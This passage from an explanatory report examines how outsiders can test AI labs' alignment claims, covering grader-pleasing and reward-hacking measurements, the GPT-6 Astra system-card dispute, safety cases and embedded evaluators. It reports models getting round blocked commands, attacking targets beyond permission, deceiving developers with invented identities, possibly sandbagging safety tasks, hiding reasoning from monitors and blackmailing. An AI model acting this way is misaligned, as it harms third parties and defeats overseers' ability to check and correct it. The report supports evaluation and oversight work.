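The researchers compare odds as well as percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. By the figures in the table, believing that the grader wanted the task finished about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the change in its conduct came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which led it to behave honestly.

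To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gap always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5, as Redwood expected.

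These results are good evidence that capability training can make a model more attentive to its grader. They don't show how the released o3 behaves, because it had safety training before release. The measurements cover mostly coding tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents favours one party for reasons unrelated to the model's loyalties.

Outsiders can use the method on open models, as the gpt-oss-120b experiments show. For a closed model, they need permission to fine-tune it, and they also need checkpoints that the lab doesn't release if they want to compare stages of training. Apollo could measure the o3 run only because it worked with OpenAI. A lab could publish this gap for each new model, and a small gap would be more reassuring than another perfect score on a honeypot.

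### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Critics questioned whether any of the published tests could support OpenAI's claim that Astra was the world's most aligned model. The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several of those tests. The table shows the rate at which each model misbehaved, except in the last row, which shows the number of times.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
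| Tried to get round a command that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target in an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work, with the usual rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
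| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI built the tests with the blocked command and the warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them. OpenAI built the hacking test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and says it made no training environments to target that test, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. It also cautions that the test covers only two planted services, so it gives limited evidence about other tasks.

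Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was not reassured by the zeros in the table. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, quotes him as saying that a fall from a high rate to almost nothing looks like "whack-a-mole", in which a developer suppresses particular behaviours and leaves the underlying drives alone. The results fit his view, since Astra's rate of bad behaviour fell to zero on two tests that resemble the attack but fell only partway in everyday work. A less worrying explanation also fits: attacking a planted server is plainly wrong, while office work and coding involve harder judgements about what the user has allowed. The tests were built after training, so Astra can't have trained on them, but Greenblatt's concern remains because the training penalised similar behaviour.

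The simulated coding tasks are the most realistic evidence, and the gap of 73 to 34 in serious flags is very unlikely to be chance. OpenAI took real tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model write that turn again while another model simulated the tools. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these runs, and Sol in 2.8%. After OpenAI removed every task where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

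OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, but it also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra's chains of thought revealing less. OpenAI could check this by scoring the same runs with a monitor that sees only the models' actions. In its other tests, such monitors worked better on Astra than on Sol.

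The UK AI Security Institute's results are less favourable. It simulated hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra went beyond its permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went beyond its permitted targets in 2 of 500 runs. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

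Astra often considered that the hacking environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. Such suspicion can make a model's score look worse as well as better, because the model may attack a target it believes isn't real. The institute doesn't find this very comforting, since models from other companies had attacked real systems that they wrongly decided were simulated.

Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. OpenAI concedes in the system card that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer called the launch irresponsible, but credited OpenAI for publishing many unflattering results.

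Astra probably behaves better than Sol in the kind of work people give it. The larger claim, that it is better aligned, needs evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't expect anyone to check, and the published tests provide little of that.

### What a safety case could add

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In those industries, engineers develop the case from the start of a project and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Frontier AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to argue that a finished model can be released because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is considered safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing.

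If a lab published a case covering its pretraining and post-training choices and the risks it was trying to reduce, outsiders would learn which methods it used on a released model and why it expected them to work. OpenAI's September guidelines on documenting RL runs go some way towards this.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made. The company writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so a published case would help outsiders most if someone independent had seen the evidence behind it.

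### What evaluators have seen so far

Labs used to give outside evaluators little more than a model to test. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving evaluators early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the argument because it hopes to be one of those evaluators, but its three days with Astra illustrate the point well.

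Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

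Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, has the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, and it gives training information as an example. METR may therefore be able to see how many constitution documents were used to train a released Claude model but not be allowed to publish the number. It could still help the public by saying whether Anthropic's description of its training is accurate.

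OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are narrower but deal more directly with training. According to Mowshowitz, the four organisations are Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether a model could secretly work against its developers. One claim it will test is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight, and for this it will see relevant training data and records of training interventions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, with access to checkpoints and transcripts from training. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, but it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

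Apollo's terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may request redactions of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

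All of this is voluntary, and the companies choose who examines them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

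### Who could check the fall from 65% to 19%

Kutasov and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which training on a large set of constitution documents and positive stories cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Different people could check different parts of Anthropic's account of this result.

| Part of the story | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is a fair test of blackmail | Anyone | The published scenario and a model to run it on |
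| The rate was 65% without the documents and 19% with them | Anthropic, or an evaluator with employee-like access | Both experimental models |
| The content of the documents caused the fall | Anthropic, or an evaluator with the computing power to train models | A copy trained on as much unrelated text |
| Such documents reduce blackmail in other models | Researchers with an open base model | New documents written by Anthropic's published process |
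| Anthropic trains its released models on such documents | An embedded evaluator, or the EU's AI Office | Training records |
| The released models rarely blackmail anyone | Any customer | Scenarios that the model won't recognise |
| They behave well because of the documents | In practice, only Anthropic | A second copy of a released model, trained without the documents |

Cho and colleagues have done most of the research on other models. They found a drop of 18.5 percentage points, which supports the method. But that is much smaller than Anthropic's 46 points, and they used different models and documents, so their result can't confirm the size of Anthropic's.

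An evaluator inside Anthropic could check the two percentages with fairly little effort by running the scenario on both models, without seeing any training documents. A customer can't check them by testing Claude, because both percentages describe experimental models.
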